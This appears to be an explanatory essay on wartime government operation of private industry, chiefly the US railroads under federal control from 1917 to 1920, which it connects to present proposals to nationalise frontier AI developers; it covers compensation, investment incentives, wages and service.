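# Wartime government operation of private industries, its effects on investment and management, and the case of AI developers

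## What it means for a government to operate a private industry

Governments at war have often taken over the management of railways, telegraph lines, coal mines and factories that they did not own and did not intend to keep. In the United States the practice goes back at least to April 1861, when the Secretary of War put an officer in charge of the railway and telegraph lines between Washington and Annapolis after southern sympathisers had wrecked them. Justice Felix Frankfurter listed that episode first in a table of presidential seizures attached to his opinion in the U.S. Supreme Court's 1952 steel seizure case.

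Operational control means that the government decides how to run a business while private owners keep legal title to it. In a seizure, the government takes possession of the business, often to end a strike or a refusal to comply. Decontrol is the return of the business to its owners.

The subject has come up again for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. This is because only a few firms build such systems, as *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out, and because *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) and other works treat the systems as a national strategic asset. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists nationalising AI developers among a government's options and calls for a review of past nationalisations. Ackerman, in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, demands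 nationalisation because he distrusts the owners. Adam Thierer argues against it in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

### Four forms of state power

Newspapers and campaigners use "takeover" for at least four different arrangements. The differences are easier to see with a hypothetical factory that makes 1,000 water pumps a month and earns its owners $2 million a year.

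Regulation leaves the owners in control. A government may cap the price of a pump or limit the working day, and the rule applies to every pump maker. The owners still choose how many pumps to make and who runs the factory. They keep the $2 million, and if the price cap makes the factory lose money, they bear the loss.

A compulsory priority order gives the government more control over a factory's production but leaves its management to the company. Suppose the navy needs 600 pumps by 1 March. Title I of the Defense Production Act, a US law of 1950, lets the President make the company accept that order and fill it ahead of its other customers' orders. Officials attach priority ratings and delivery dates to particular contracts, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress. Agencies can also allocate materials, services and facilities, according to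 the GAO, the congressional audit office. The navy pays for the pumps, and the owners keep any profit from the order. The Act once included a separate power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse on 30 June 1953, the CRS told Congress in 2025, so the remaining power over orders does not allow the government to take the factory. The CRS's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) gave 30 September 2026 as the expiry date for most of the Act and described a bill to extend it by five years.

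Under operational control, the government makes the decisions itself. It may run a pump factory through the night, or stop making pumps. In December 1917 the War Department requisitioned a carpet company's works in Lowell, Massachusetts, so that another firm could make cartridges there. Often, though, the same people keep doing the same work. When the Secretary of the Interior took possession of most of the country's coal mines in May 1943, the government made mine officials agree to act as its agents, ordered every mine to fly the American flag, and had placards reading "United States Property" posted.

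The treatment of profit and loss under operational control is less settled. In *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951), a case about one of those mines, four justices of the U.S. Supreme Court reasoned that a government running a business normally takes the profits and bears the losses, like any other proprietor, unless it has agreed otherwise with the owner. Justice Reed, who cast the fifth vote for the result, rejected that rule and thought the government owed the owner only for losses that its own acts had caused.

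The owner also has a claim to just compensation, which the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires when the government takes private property for public use. For a temporary taking, this is ordinarily the value of the property's use, in effect a rent. On the four justices' view, if the pump factory earns $3 million in a year under the navy, the navy keeps the $3 million and owes the owners a fair rent. If the factory loses $1 million, the navy absorbs the loss and may still owe the rent. Reed thought that nobody could know the rental value of a working railroad for an uncertain period, and said this was why Congress had guaranteed the railroads' earnings in the First World War.

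Nationalisation means that the government acquires ownership, whether or not it changes the managers. The government pays for the pump factory once and takes all profits and losses from then on, and no private owner is waiting to take the factory back. A history of American nationalisation from the Democracy Collaborative, a research group sympathetic to public ownership, also distinguishes nationalisation from subsidies and rescues by ownership and control.

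| Form | Who decides output | Who hires the managers | Who receives the profit | Who bears the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation | Owners, within general rules | Owners | Owners | Owners |
| Compulsory priority orders | Owners, but government orders come first | Owners | Owners | Owners |
| Operational control | Government | Government, which may keep the existing ones | Normally the government, which pays the owners compensation | Normally the government |
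| Nationalisation | Government | Government, which may keep the existing ones | Government | Government |

The arrangements in the bottom two rows can look almost identical while government control lasts. In an earlier case about seized coal mines, the Supreme Court treated the mines as government facilities as fully as if the government had held title. The two arrangements differ when control ends, because under operational control the owner gets the business back, along with whatever the government has built, worn out or promised to the workforce.

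Lawmakers have kept these ideas apart more carefully than commentators have. The U.S. Congress declared that the Federal Control Act of 1918, which governed the wartime operation of the railroads, was an emergency measure and did not prejudge future policy on the "ownership, control, or regulation of carriers". An article from the Independent Institute, by contrast, calls the same episode the "nationalization of the railroads", though the companies kept their property throughout. The opposite confusion appears in the AI debate, where Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) applies the word to federal ownership stakes in AI companies. A minority stake gives the government a share of the profit and perhaps some votes, but it doesn't by itself put officials in charge of the company.

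### Why governments take over

Frankfurter's table gives a stated reason for most of the seizures in it, and five reasons cover nearly all of them:

- congestion, as on the US railroads in December 1917, when traffic had outrun the companies' ability to move it;
- strikes, as at North American Aviation's plant in Inglewood, California, which President Roosevelt, in *Executive Order 8773* (1941), told the Secretary of War to take over and operate;
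- refusal of orders, as at the Federal Enameling and Stamping Company in Pennsylvania, which failed to fill a compulsory order in 1918;
- bad management, as at Brewster Aeronautical, which was behind on its deliveries of Army and Navy aircraft in 1942;
- distrust of the owners or their officers, as at Triumph Explosives, where investigators in 1942 found $1.4 million in overpayments to procurement officers, presumably bribes.

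Most of the seizures involved labour disputes. For the years 1941 to 1946, Frankfurter listed more than fifty seizures connected with labour disputes and only eight unconnected with them. When the Navy took over Brewster, Time reported that it was the fifth American firm the government had seized since war began in Europe, and that the other four had all been in the middle of labour trouble. Some seizures had more than one reason. Frankfurter gave both labour difficulties and congestion as causes of the railroad takeover. The government seized the properties of the mail-order company Montgomery Ward over a labour dispute, and Roosevelt said in *Statement on the Seizure of Montgomery Ward Co. Properties* that the company was setting aside wartime policy because its head disliked the procedure.

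The Selective Service Act of 1948 lets the President take possession of a plant if its owner refuses to prioritize a government order placed under the Act. Congress set no expiry date on this power. Under such a law, the takeover is the penalty that makes the order compulsory, so the government may seize a factory it never wanted to run.

The reason for a takeover tends to determine how much the government changes at a company. A seizure to end a strike requires little beyond new terms for the workforce, and North American Aviation's owners got their plant back once both sides agreed on wages and union membership. At Brewster and Triumph, where the complaint was about management, new directors and officers took over.

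### Investment by an operator who expects to leave

Suppose a railway could build a yard for sorting freight wagons into trains. The yard costs $10 million and saves $1 million a year in fuel and labour, so it pays for itself in ten years. If the railway borrows the money at 5 per cent, it takes a little over fourteen years. A private owner who expects to hold the line for decades may well build it.

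A government that expects to return the railway in two years would spend $10 million on the yard, save $2 million and leave the owner with decades of further savings, so it has no financial reason to build. It might build anyway if the yard would get troops and coal to the ports, a benefit that doesn't appear in the railway's accounts, but it would then spend $8 million more than it recovers and give the yard to the owner at decontrol.

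The obvious remedy is to charge the owner for part of the cost. The government might bear $2 million, which is what the yard saves during the two years of government operation, and bill the owner for the other $8 million. If traffic stays at its wartime level, the owner recovers that in eight years and can complain only about the interest. If the war traffic disappears and the yard saves only $300,000 a year, recovering the $8 million takes almost 27 years. The owner will then say that the government wanted the yard for its troop trains and should pay for it, and the government will answer that the yard is a permanent improvement to the owner's property.

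Engineering can't settle this, because the dispute is about what the owner would have done without the war. Both sides also have reason to slant their answers. An owner who had been planning such a yard for years benefits from saying nothing and waiting for the government to order it. Officials benefit from describing war work as betterments, the accounting term for additions and improvements to a property, as distinct from repairs.

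When the U.S. Congress passed the Federal Control Act in 1918, it anticipated disputes over who should pay for improvements to the railroads. The Act allowed the President to order a railroad to build, lend it the money at interest and charge the cost to the company. The company could then claim for any loss, and if the two sides failed to agree, the claim went to a board of referees and, if necessary, to court. The government could recover the cost of improvements "not justly chargeable to the United States", so who paid depended on how "justly" was interpreted.

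Owners have their own reasons not to invest while the government is in control. If the government pays them a fixed sum and keeps any surplus, an owner who builds the yard at his own expense loses the first years of savings to the government. Congress addressed this by raising the railroads' annual payment by a percentage of the cost of approved improvements. At 5 per cent, the yard would bring its owner an extra $500,000 a year during control. But he would still bear the risk that post-war traffic would be too light to justify the yard, and he could not know when control would end.

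A temporary operator has the opposite incentive with repairs. It can skip them, report lower costs and leave before the track fails. The next holder of the property must then pay for the deferred maintenance. A duty to return the property in good condition helps, but someone has to define good condition. Suppose that the owner used to spend $3 million a year on upkeep, and the government continues to spend that amount while prices rise by half. The money now buys two-thirds as much work. After two years the property needs overdue repairs that would cost $3 million at the new prices, although spending never fell. Under the Federal Control Act, the parties had to weigh both past spending and the actual condition of the property. In this example, the government would meet the spending test but fail the condition test.

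### How to measure the effects

The investment problem should be visible in capital spending. Gross capital spending is everything the operator spends on new plant and equipment, and net capital spending subtracts the value of what wears out or is scrapped over the same period. A railway that buys $50 million of new wagons while $45 million worth of old ones wear out has a net investment of only $5 million. Deferred maintenance should also be counted, since a railway can show positive net investment in wagons while its track decays.

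The usual measure of how a business is run is the operating ratio, which is operating expenses divided by operating revenue. A railway with revenue of $100 million and expenses of $70 million has a ratio of 70 per cent. A lower ratio leaves more for owners and investment. Delays, such as how late trains run or how long a subscriber waits for a telephone, are closer to what customers notice.

Comparing any of these measures before and after a wartime takeover is misleading. If wages and fuel rise by 30 per cent at the railway with the 70 per cent ratio while the government holds fares steady, expenses rise to $91 million and the ratio to 91 per cent, even though the same staff are running the same trains. If the government later raises fares by 30 per cent, the ratio falls back to 70 per cent without any improvement in management. Changes in traffic also distort the comparison. A line built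 for 100 trains a day will run late with 130, whoever is in charge, and when the extra trains disappear after the war, the returning owners will look like better managers than they are.

Historians can correct for some of this by restating spending in constant prices, counting tons carried instead of dollars earned, or comparing the seized business with similar ones that the government left alone. Comparison is the best method available, but it has two weaknesses. If the government takes over a whole industry, as it did with the railroads, there may be no similar businesses left to compare. When it takes over single plants, it tends to pick those already in trouble. Brewster was late with its aircraft before the Navy arrived, so some of any later improvement might have happened without the Navy.

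The judges in the *Pewee* case had a full set of accounts but still disagreed about the government's responsibility for the mine's losses. The company's mine lost $36,128.96 during the government's five months in possession. The Court of Claims, which heard money claims against the United States, attributed $2,241.26 of that, about 6 per cent, to government operation, mostly extra payments to miners that followed a War Labor Board ruling. Justice Black and the three justices who joined him thought it did not matter whether the mine would have lost more without the seizure, because the government had chosen to become the operator. Justice Reed thought the case depended entirely on that comparison and that the lower court had made it correctly. The four dissenters agreed that the comparison was decisive but thought the record was insufficient to make it, because nobody had shown that Pewee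 could have kept its mine open without making the same payments, or what a longer strike would have cost it.

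## US railroads, 1917–1920: legal authority, payment and organisation

The US government ran the country's railroads for 26 months, from 28 December 1917 to 1 March 1920. President Woodrow Wilson put his Treasury Secretary, William G. McAdoo, in charge. McAdoo's *Report to the President* (1918) lists 2,905 companies, about 397,000 miles of track and 1.7 million employees in the system at the end of 1916. Congress based the owners' payment on past earnings, so nobody had to estimate what a line would have earned without government control. The judges in the *Pewee* case tried to make that kind of estimate a generation later.

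### The crisis of 1917

The railroads were short of money well before the United States went to war. In 1910 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), the federal agency that regulated railroad rates, gained the power to suspend a proposed rate increase until the railroad showed it was reasonable. Dixon (1922), in *Railroads and Government*, dates a decline in railroad credit to the same period. Cunningham (1921), in *The Railroads under Government Operation*, describes falling net income and companies unprepared for the traffic that arrived in 1915. According to Martorelli (2024) in the magazine *Financial History*, 82 railroads were bankrupt by the end of 1915 and court-appointed receivers were running about a sixth of the network. Net income rose 31 per cent that year, but only because the companies cut maintenance and bought fewer locomotives and cars.

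War exports then raised the railroads' net operating income to a record of more than $1 billion in 1916, though this was still under 6 per cent of the value of their property. *Combination of Railroads*, a law article of the period, gives returns for the year to June 1916 of 6.64 per cent in the East, 5.26 per cent in the South and 5.43 per cent in the West. Rising expenses reduced earnings again in 1917. The railroads were therefore poor investments, but they were not failing. Congress later set their payment using a period that included 1916, their best year.

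Export freight reached the Atlantic ports faster than ships could take it away, and loaded cars stood in the terminals as improvised warehouses. Those cars could not return for reloading, so the West and South ran short of cars, as EBSCO's *The Use of US Railroads During Wartime* explains. In April 1917 railroad executives set up the Railroads' War Board, a committee of five, to run the competing companies as one system. It moved equipment to the busiest areas, embargoed shipments to blocked areas and insisted on full loads. This had worked fairly well by July, but Martorelli's figures show that the improvement did not last.

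| 1917 | Loaded cars held at eastern terminals and ports | National shortage of empty cars |
|---|---|---|
| February | more than 145,000 | 145,000 |
| July | 60,000 | 33,000 |
| Early November | more than 180,000 | more than 148,000 |

The relapse had several causes. Ships could not sail because coal had not reached them, and shippers who feared a shortage of cars held on to empty ones, which made the shortage worse. The army drafted some 70,000 railroad workers, according to *Railroad War Board*. Government priority orders also contributed. Several departments had urgent freight at once, and putting one car ahead of another did not clear the pier where both had to unload. Priority shipments for the Army filled the Atlantic terminals, yet government freight did not always get the priority the railroads had promised. EBSCO's *The Railway Control Act* reports that by the end of the year, coal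 for heating and for ships was stuck hundreds of miles from the coast.

In late November the War Board, without clear legal authority, ordered the companies to pool all locomotives, freight cars, terminals and track east of Chicago. *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* treats the Board's joint use of terminals and tracks as a violation of the Sherman Antitrust Act, the main federal law against combinations between competitors. Under pooling, if the Board sent one railroad's freight over a rival's shorter line, the rival earned the revenue, and the Board could not make it pay any back.

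In its *Special report of commission* (1917), sent to Congress on 1 December, the ICC discussed operating the railroads as a unified system for the length of the war. According to *Financial History*, the ICC doubted that voluntary measures could ever be enough. It told Congress that it could either suspend most of the antitrust laws so that the companies could operate as one, or take over the railroads.

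Wilson chose the takeover. In the accompanying statement, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems* (Wilson, 1917), he praised the executives and blamed the limits of their authority. He wrote that unified operation meant "a serious dislocation of earnings" and that the committee had no power to compensate the companies that lost by it. Several had already suffered by following its orders. This was a better argument for control than a complaint about management, since a railroad with a guaranteed income has little reason to care which line carries the freight. Suspending the antitrust laws would have made pooling legal, but the losing companies would still have had to bargain with the winners for a share of the earnings.

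Wilson also had a financial motive. The railroads and the Treasury were borrowing from the same investors, and he wanted their borrowing under common direction. He gave McAdoo's position at the Treasury as one reason for appointing him.

### The proclamation of December 1917

Wilson's authority came from a clause in the Army Appropriations Act of 29 August 1916, which Congress had passed more than seven months before the United States entered the war. The clause allowed the President, in time of war and acting through the Secretary of War, to take over any or all of the country's transport systems. He could use them to move troops and war material, excluding other traffic if necessary, and for other purposes connected with the emergency. The last phrase was broad enough to cover ordinary civilian freight.

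President Wilson issued the proclamation on 26 December 1917 and took possession of the railroads at noon on 28 December (Wilson, 1917). For accounting purposes, control began at midnight on 31 December, which avoided splitting the December accounts. The proclamation covered the railroads and much that belonged to them, including coastal steamship lines, sleeping cars, warehouses and the telegraph lines that served the trains, but not street railways.

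Very little changed on the first day. Boards, officers and employees were to carry on in their companies' names until McAdoo, as Director General of Railroads, ordered otherwise. Federal and state regulation also continued, subject to McAdoo's orders, which had "paramount authority". Companies could keep paying regular dividends and bond interest. Creditors could still sue but could not seize railroad property without McAdoo's written consent.

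The 1916 clause, as Wilson quoted it, did not mention payment. He told McAdoo to negotiate with the companies on the basis of their average net operating income over the three years to June 1917, and he declared that the proclamation did not impair the owners' right to just compensation. He needed Congress to guarantee the money, and on 4 January 1918 he asked for that guarantee and for $500 million, as *President Outlines Views in Address* reported. A railroad could refuse the formula and go to arbitration, according to *Government Will Furnish Equipment* (1917), a newspaper account from the week of the takeover.

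### The Federal Control Act

The U.S. Congress (1918) passed the Federal Control Act on 21 March, almost three months after the takeover. Its first section authorised the President to guarantee each railroad an annual sum, known as the standard return, of up to its average annual railway operating income for the three years to 30 June 1917. The ICC calculated this average, and neither side could dispute its certificate when making an agreement. Any earnings above the guaranteed sum belonged to the United States.

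The companies had to pay the special war taxes of October 1917 out of their own funds, which in effect reduced the guarantee. Ordinary taxes came out of operating revenue.

Section 1 let the President agree a different amount where the three-year average would be "plainly inequitable", as it might be for a company that was bankrupt or half-built during those years. The grounds were receivership, periods without operation, recent spending that earnings did not yet reflect, and undeveloped or abnormal conditions in general. For example, a railroad that opened an expensive branch in the spring of 1917 would have had only a few weeks of the branch's earnings in its average. Because so much of the network was in receivership in 1915, many companies could plausibly ask for special treatment.

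Each agreement also had to ensure that the owner got the property back "in substantially as good repair and in substantially as complete equipment" as at the start. The parties had to provide for depreciation and reserves, and to settle any difference at the end of control. Congress did not define "substantially", which left room for the dispute described earlier over whether to measure upkeep by spending or by the property's condition.

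Sections 2 and 3 dealt with companies that had not signed an agreement. The President could pay them up to 90 per cent of the estimated compensation while the amount was in dispute. Once the final amount was set, the government paid any shortfall, or the company repaid any excess, with 6 per cent interest. A company that took the money accepted all the Act's provisions. Either side could bring the claim before three referees appointed by the ICC, who could call witnesses and inspect the property. The President could then agree to pay up to the amount the referees reported. If there was still no agreement, the case went to the Court of Claims, which treated the referees' report as sufficient evidence unless someone disproved it.

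The interim payments mattered because the negotiations were slow. In September 1918, more than eight months into federal control, McAdoo could report only that the two sides were approaching a satisfactory contract. By the end of July he had advanced the companies $203.7 million to cover dividends, maturing debts, back wages and other needs. Almost $44 million of this was a one-year loan at 6 per cent to the New York, New Haven & Hartford to pay debts that had fallen due.

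Congress also limited what owners could do with their income. Under section 5, a company needed the President's approval to pay dividends above the regular rate it had paid in the three base years. Under section 7, it needed his approval to issue new shares or bonds, which he could buy at no more than face value. Section 4 added a return on approved betterments, at a percentage the President set.

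Section 6 put the $500 million that Wilson had requested into a revolving fund. He could use the fund and the railroads' earnings to run the system, pay the owners, buy equipment and lend money for improvements. The same company officers handled the money from operations as before, but it was now government property, and the fund covered any shortfall. The fund was only about half of what the railroads had earned in 1916, so the government could pay the guarantee only if the railroads continued to earn most of it.

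Section 10 let the President set freight rates and passenger fares by filing them with the ICC, which lost its power to suspend them while it investigated. The ICC could still hold a hearing if someone complained, but it had to consider that the railroads no longer competed with one another, as well as any certificate from the President that the system needed more revenue. In April 1917 the railroads had asked the ICC for an average increase of 15 per cent in freight rates, and it largely turned them down. In 1918 McAdoo raised freight rates by an average of 25 per cent on his own authority.

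Under the Act, existing laws continued to apply to the railroads except where they conflicted with the Act or with a presidential order, so *Financial History* is too broad in saying that it suspended all antitrust and anti-pooling laws. Pending antitrust cases still went to judgment, though a court could delay enforcement if the government asked. Railroads could now pool legally because the government had ordered it.

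The duration of control was a political question from the start. The International News Service reported in January 1918 that the administration's bill would keep the railroads in government hands until Congress voted to return them, and that many politicians thought control would outlast the war unless it failed badly. Congress instead set a limit in section 14, which allowed control to continue for the war and a reasonable time afterwards, up to 21 months after the President proclaimed the exchange of ratifications of a peace treaty. The President could return all the railroads sooner. Until 1 July 1918 he could also drop any line he did not need, which ended its right to compensation, and McAdoo released some short lines in this way. The disclaimer about future policy in section 16 was part of the same compromise, since it left supporters and opponents of public ownership free to resume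 their argument after the war.

The 21-month limit never applied. The Senate did not approve the Treaty of Versailles, so the period had not begun when the government returned the railroads to their owners in March 1920.

### What the formula did to both sides' accounts

A hypothetical railroad with operating incomes of $8 million, $10 million and $12 million in the three base years would have an average of $10 million. If the President agreed to pay the full average, the owner would receive $10 million a year regardless of what the line earned under federal control. If the line earned $6 million in the first year, the government would make up the other $4 million. If it earned $13 million, the government would keep the extra $3 million.

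The order of the three years does not affect the average, so a railroad whose income fell from $12 million to $8 million would also receive $10 million, more than it had lately been earning. The growing railroad would receive less than its latest income and might feel cheated. Neither payment is adjusted for inflation, so if prices rise by a fifth, the $10 million buys what $8.3 million bought before.

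Suppose McAdoo orders a new freight yard that costs $2 million and saves $200,000 a year in operating costs, and the President sets the return on betterments at 5 per cent. The government pays the owner an extra $100,000 a year and keeps the $200,000 in savings, so it is $100,000 better off in either year.

| Year | Line earns | Government pays owner | Government gains or loses |
|---|---|---|---|
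| Poor year | $6.0 million | $10.0 million | –$4.0 million |
| Good year | $13.0 million | $10.0 million | +$3.0 million |
| Poor year, with the yard | $6.2 million | $10.1 million | –$3.9 million |
| Good year, with the yard | $13.2 million | $10.1 million | +$3.1 million |

The table leaves out the cost of the yard, which the owner has to finance. If the government lends the $2 million at 6 per cent, the owner pays $120,000 a year in interest and receives $100,000 for the betterment, a loss of $20,000 a year while control lasts. After decontrol the owner still owes $2 million, and the yard must save at least $120,000 a year to cover the interest. The owner also earned the 5 per cent only on the net addition. If the new yard replaced one that stood in the books at $300,000, the return would be 5 per cent of $1.7 million, or $85,000.

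The government therefore had a financial reason to order any improvement that saved more than the percentage it paid the owner, regardless of what the improvement would be worth after government control ended. The owner's protection was the right to claim for any loss. Under the guarantee, the owner also had no financial interest in how efficiently the government ran the line, but had a strong interest in its condition when returned.

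### The Railroad Administration

McAdoo announced the organisation of the United States Railroad Administration on 9 February 1918. It had eight major divisions in Washington and seven regional offices, according to the National Archives' *Records of the United States Railroad Administration [USRA]*. The regional directors were based in New York, Philadelphia, Roanoke, Atlanta and St Louis, with two in Chicago. District directors ranked below them, followed by federal managers, who were in charge of large railroads or groups of smaller ones. At the busiest junctions and ports, a terminal manager controlled all the terminals, whichever company owned them.

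The regional boundaries followed traffic more than ownership. McAdoo split the Pennsylvania and the Baltimore & Ohio railroads at the Ohio River and put the two parts of each in different regions, which a company trying to keep freight on its own tracks would hardly have done. Fast through freight between Chicago and the East was to use the more northerly lines, leaving the lines around Pittsburgh free for the coal and steel district's heavy local traffic.

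Almost all the senior operators came from the railroads. McAdoo chose experienced railroad executives as regional directors and gave them wide discretion. The proclamation had left company officers at their posts, but McAdoo soon abandoned that arrangement, writing that "no man can serve two masters". Regional directors, federal managers and general managers had to resign any office or directorship in a railroad company. Presidents who preferred to stay with their companies lost all say in operations and looked after the shareholders and creditors. Separating these two jobs, which one person used to do, gave the companies their own officers to press claims against the government.

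McAdoo said the reorganisation had saved money. The companies had employed 2,325 officers on $5,000 a year or more, at a total cost of $21.3 million, and he reported that 1,925 were now doing the same work for $16.7 million. But his own table shows that the 1,925 were only the officers on the individual railroads, while the $16.7 million also paid for 136 people in the regional and Washington offices. With them the total was 2,061, so he had cut 264 posts, not the 400 he claimed. The $4.6 million saving is calculated correctly, but it counts only salaries charged to operations, so it could include salaries that the owners went on paying to officers who stayed with their companies.

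Executive pay fell less than people had expected. In the week of the takeover, newspapers mentioned a possible maximum of $10,000 for railroad presidents. McAdoo paid his regional directors between $40,000 and $50,000, compared with as much as $100,000 under private control. He argued that junior officers had to believe a railroad career would still be worth pursuing after the war. He took no salary as Director General.

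With one operator in charge, the pooling that the War Board had attempted became routine. The Administration treated all freight cars as a single pool and ended the daily hire charges railroads had paid to use one another's cars. It overrode shippers' choice of route when another was quicker. A new route from Los Angeles to Dallas and Fort Worth was more than 500 miles shorter than one shippers had often used. Over about 60 days in one western territory, officials rerouted 8,999 cars and saved an average of 195 miles on each. In New York, Baltimore & Ohio passenger trains began to use the Pennsylvania's terminal in Manhattan, so their passengers no longer had to cross the Hudson by ferry. The two railroads also accepted each other's tickets on this route.

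McAdoo also merged the four main express companies, which carried parcels by rail, into a single private company that worked under contract. The new company paid the Administration 50.25 per cent of its gross revenue from express traffic.

Standardising equipment was a longer-term project. American railroads reportedly had 2,023 styles of freight car and almost as many kinds of locomotive. Parts were often not interchangeable, so a car that broke down far from home might have to wait for its owner to send the right one. The Administration settled on 12 types of freight car and six types of locomotive, each in two weights. By September 1918 it had ordered 100,000 cars and 1,430 locomotives. These equalled about 4 per cent of the existing cars and 2 per cent of the locomotives, so most of the fleet would have remained mixed even if they had all arrived at once.

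The federal government decided which improvements the railroads could make. In February 1918 McAdoo asked every railroad for a budget of urgent work and told managers to leave out projects that would be useful only if the companies operated separately, since they could now share facilities. The railroads requested $1.33 billion, which the Division of Capital Expenditures cut to $975 million. Later additions, mainly orders for freight cars, brought the authorised total to $1.15 billion. The Division favoured work that increased capacity over work that only saved money or improved convenience, which met wartime needs better than it served owners planning for peacetime.

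The most lasting decisions may have been about wages. McAdoo appointed a Railroad Wage Commission, which recommended increases of up to 43 per cent for the lowest paid, tapering to nothing at $250 a month. The percentages applied to wages at the end of 1915, so workers who had already had a rise since then gained less than these figures suggest. In May 1918 McAdoo largely accepted the pay scale, but he rejected the commission's advice to leave hours unchanged during the war and adopted an eight-hour day as the basis for pay. He then raised the pay of some 500,000 mechanics and other shop workers by a further 13 cents or so an hour on average, with time and a half for overtime. He also ordered equal pay for women and for Black employees doing the same work as white men.

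These wage awards added a cost that depended on decisions in Washington, while the owners' guaranteed income stayed the same. McAdoo expected higher freight rates and fares to cover the wage increases and more expensive fuel and supplies, but he admitted that this was "more or less conjectural" because higher charges might drive traffic away.

Walker D. Hines, who had been McAdoo's assistant, succeeded him in January 1919. Hines kept the regional structure but moved accounting and purchasing into separate divisions. He also continued to centralise labour relations. Boards of adjustment set up in 1918 already handled disputes over working conditions, and in 1919 and 1920 the Administration signed national agreements with the railway unions. These agreements set nationwide rules on matters that each company had once negotiated for itself, and the owners inherited those rules when they got their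 railroads back.

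## US railroads: service and investment during and after federal control

The freight blockade that had prompted the takeover lasted about four months into federal control. When McAdoo took charge, the eastern lines held about 180,000 more loaded cars than normal. In a later report he listed 62,247 delayed carloads inside the congested region, north of the Ohio and Potomac rivers and east of Chicago and the Mississippi, and another 85,863 held at its edges. These total about 148,000, not 180,000, so he may have been counting different things. He dated the end of the congestion to about 1 May 1918. Cunningham (1929), in *Transportation*, a survey of the railroads after the war, agrees that clearing it took only a few months.

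### Service under federal control

Conditions worsened in January 1918, when blizzards brought many lines almost to a standstill and the railroads loaded 79,131 fewer cars of coal than in January 1917. By 1 February, 22 per cent of the blast furnaces in the East had shut down. The railroads carried about 750,000 tons of food for the Allies in January, short of the target of about 1.16 million. The Administration sent empty boxcars into the western grain states ahead of other traffic, and by 15 March it had filled the Allies' ships and had 6,318 more carloads of food waiting at the ports. Coal loadings were higher than a year earlier in every month from February.

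Freight had piled up because nobody could unload it at its destination, and McAdoo concluded that the tracks had seldom been the bottleneck. The Administration therefore began to control what entered the system. Under its permit rules, as *Financial History* (2024) explains, a shipper could load a train only after being assured that it would be unloaded promptly. This freed cars for other work, but some freight now waited at the factory instead of in a siding, so the drop in stranded cars overstates how much service improved.

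The volume of traffic is better evidence. In April 1918 the larger railroads produced 8.9 per cent more ton-miles (one ton carried one mile) than in April 1917, with 5.1 per cent more freight cars in service. The average carload rose from 25.7 to 29.4 tons. The railroads also delivered 13 per cent more cars of coal to Lake Erie for shipment by water in the 1918 season than in 1917, and the average delay at the docks fell from 2.3 days to 1.45. Cunningham reports that the railroads produced more transportation in 1918 than in any earlier year.

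Not all of this improvement was due to federal control. The War Board had already moved 107 locomotives to the East from other regions, and the Administration gained another 200 from an order that manufacturers could not deliver to Russia. The weather also improved in the spring, and because nearly every railroad was under federal control, nobody can tell how much that alone would have helped.

Passengers gave up some convenience to make room for freight and troops. Two competing companies had each run a 20-hour service from New York to Chicago on the same timetable. McAdoo cut duplicate services like this, removing trains that had run about 47 million miles a year in the East and West. *Financial History* puts the reduction at more than 10 per cent of passenger train-miles. The Administration also replaced 564 ticket offices with 101 shared ones. In August 1918 McAdoo acknowledged complaints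 of overcrowding and asked the public not to travel unnecessarily. The Administration had moved about 4.3 million troops in the first half of the year, which left fewer coaches for other passengers.

A shortage of 148,000 freight cars in November 1917 had become a small surplus by November 1918. After the armistice, shippers and passengers were less willing to accept restrictions, and in 1919 the Administration let shippers choose their own routes again and send partly full cars. It also restored some passenger services. It thus gave up some of its most effective tools while the railroads were still under government control.

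The shortages returned in 1920, mostly after the owners had regained control. Freight traffic was only about 1 per cent heavier than in 1918, but Cunningham describes car shortages, congestion and embargoes. The average freight train covered 10.3 miles an hour between terminals, including stops. An unauthorised strike by switchmen, who sort cars in the yards, added to the delays that spring. Under unified control, the Administration had made good use of the cars by pooling them and sending them all over the country without regard to ownership. The companies then had to recover their cars, which was expensive, and many were still travelling home empty in 1921.

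### Wages, rates and the cost to the Treasury

The government lost money because costs rose faster than charges. Cunningham estimated that wage increases, shorter hours and overtime added about $1 billion a year to the payroll, or about $500 per employee. On 25 May 1918 McAdoo ordered increases of 25 per cent in freight rates and about 18 per cent on average in passenger fares. But he backdated the main wage award to 1 January, so he had to pay several months of higher wages out of revenue earned at the old rates. In 1919 the companies pressed for another general rate increase, but Hines did not grant one.

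According to ICC statistics, operating revenue on the larger railroads rose from about $3.6 billion in 1916 to $5.1 billion in 1919, while operating expenses rose from about $2.4 billion to $4.4 billion. The operating ratio, which is expenses as a share of revenue, rose from about 66 per cent in 1916 to 82 per cent in 1918 and 85 per cent in 1919. Much of this increase reflects the government's decision about rates rather than a collapse in management. If charges in 1919 had been 10 per cent higher and traffic had stayed the same, the ratio would have been about 77 per cent.

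Estimates of the Treasury's loss differ mainly in what they include. Revenue covered operating expenses during federal control, but according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads* it fell about $642 million short of the income Congress had guaranteed the owners. James C. Davis, who later settled the Railroad Administration's accounts as Director General, put the full cost of the 26 months at about $1.1 billion. When federal control ended, the government also promised the railroads more than $530 million, chiefly to guarantee their income for six more months. Some critics add this to Davis's figure for a total above $1.6 billion, though part of that arose after the government stopped running the railroads.

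Even $642 million is a poor measure of waste. The railroads took in about $5 billion a year, so rates and fares about 6 per cent higher throughout federal control would have covered it, again assuming no loss of traffic. Taxpayers covered costs that shippers and passengers would otherwise have paid. Private managers might have resisted some of the wage increases, but employees were already threatening to strike in 1917. In July 1920, after the owners had regained control, a new Railroad Labor Board awarded a further increase averaging 22 per cent, worth more than $600 million a year.

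### Capital spending and who paid for it

The government spent about $1.2 billion on improvements and equipment during federal control. Cunningham's accounts give $592 million for 1918, $571 million for 1919 and an estimated $37 million for the first two months of 1920. The table compares these amounts with the companies' gross spending afterwards, adjusting both for price changes with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' wholesale price index (base year 1926).

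| Year | Who ran the railroads | Gross capital spending | In 1926 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1918 | Government | $592 million | $451 million |
| 1919 | Government | $571 million | $412 million |
| 1920 | Government for two months, then owners | $653 million | $423 million |
| 1921 | Owners | $557 million | $571 million |
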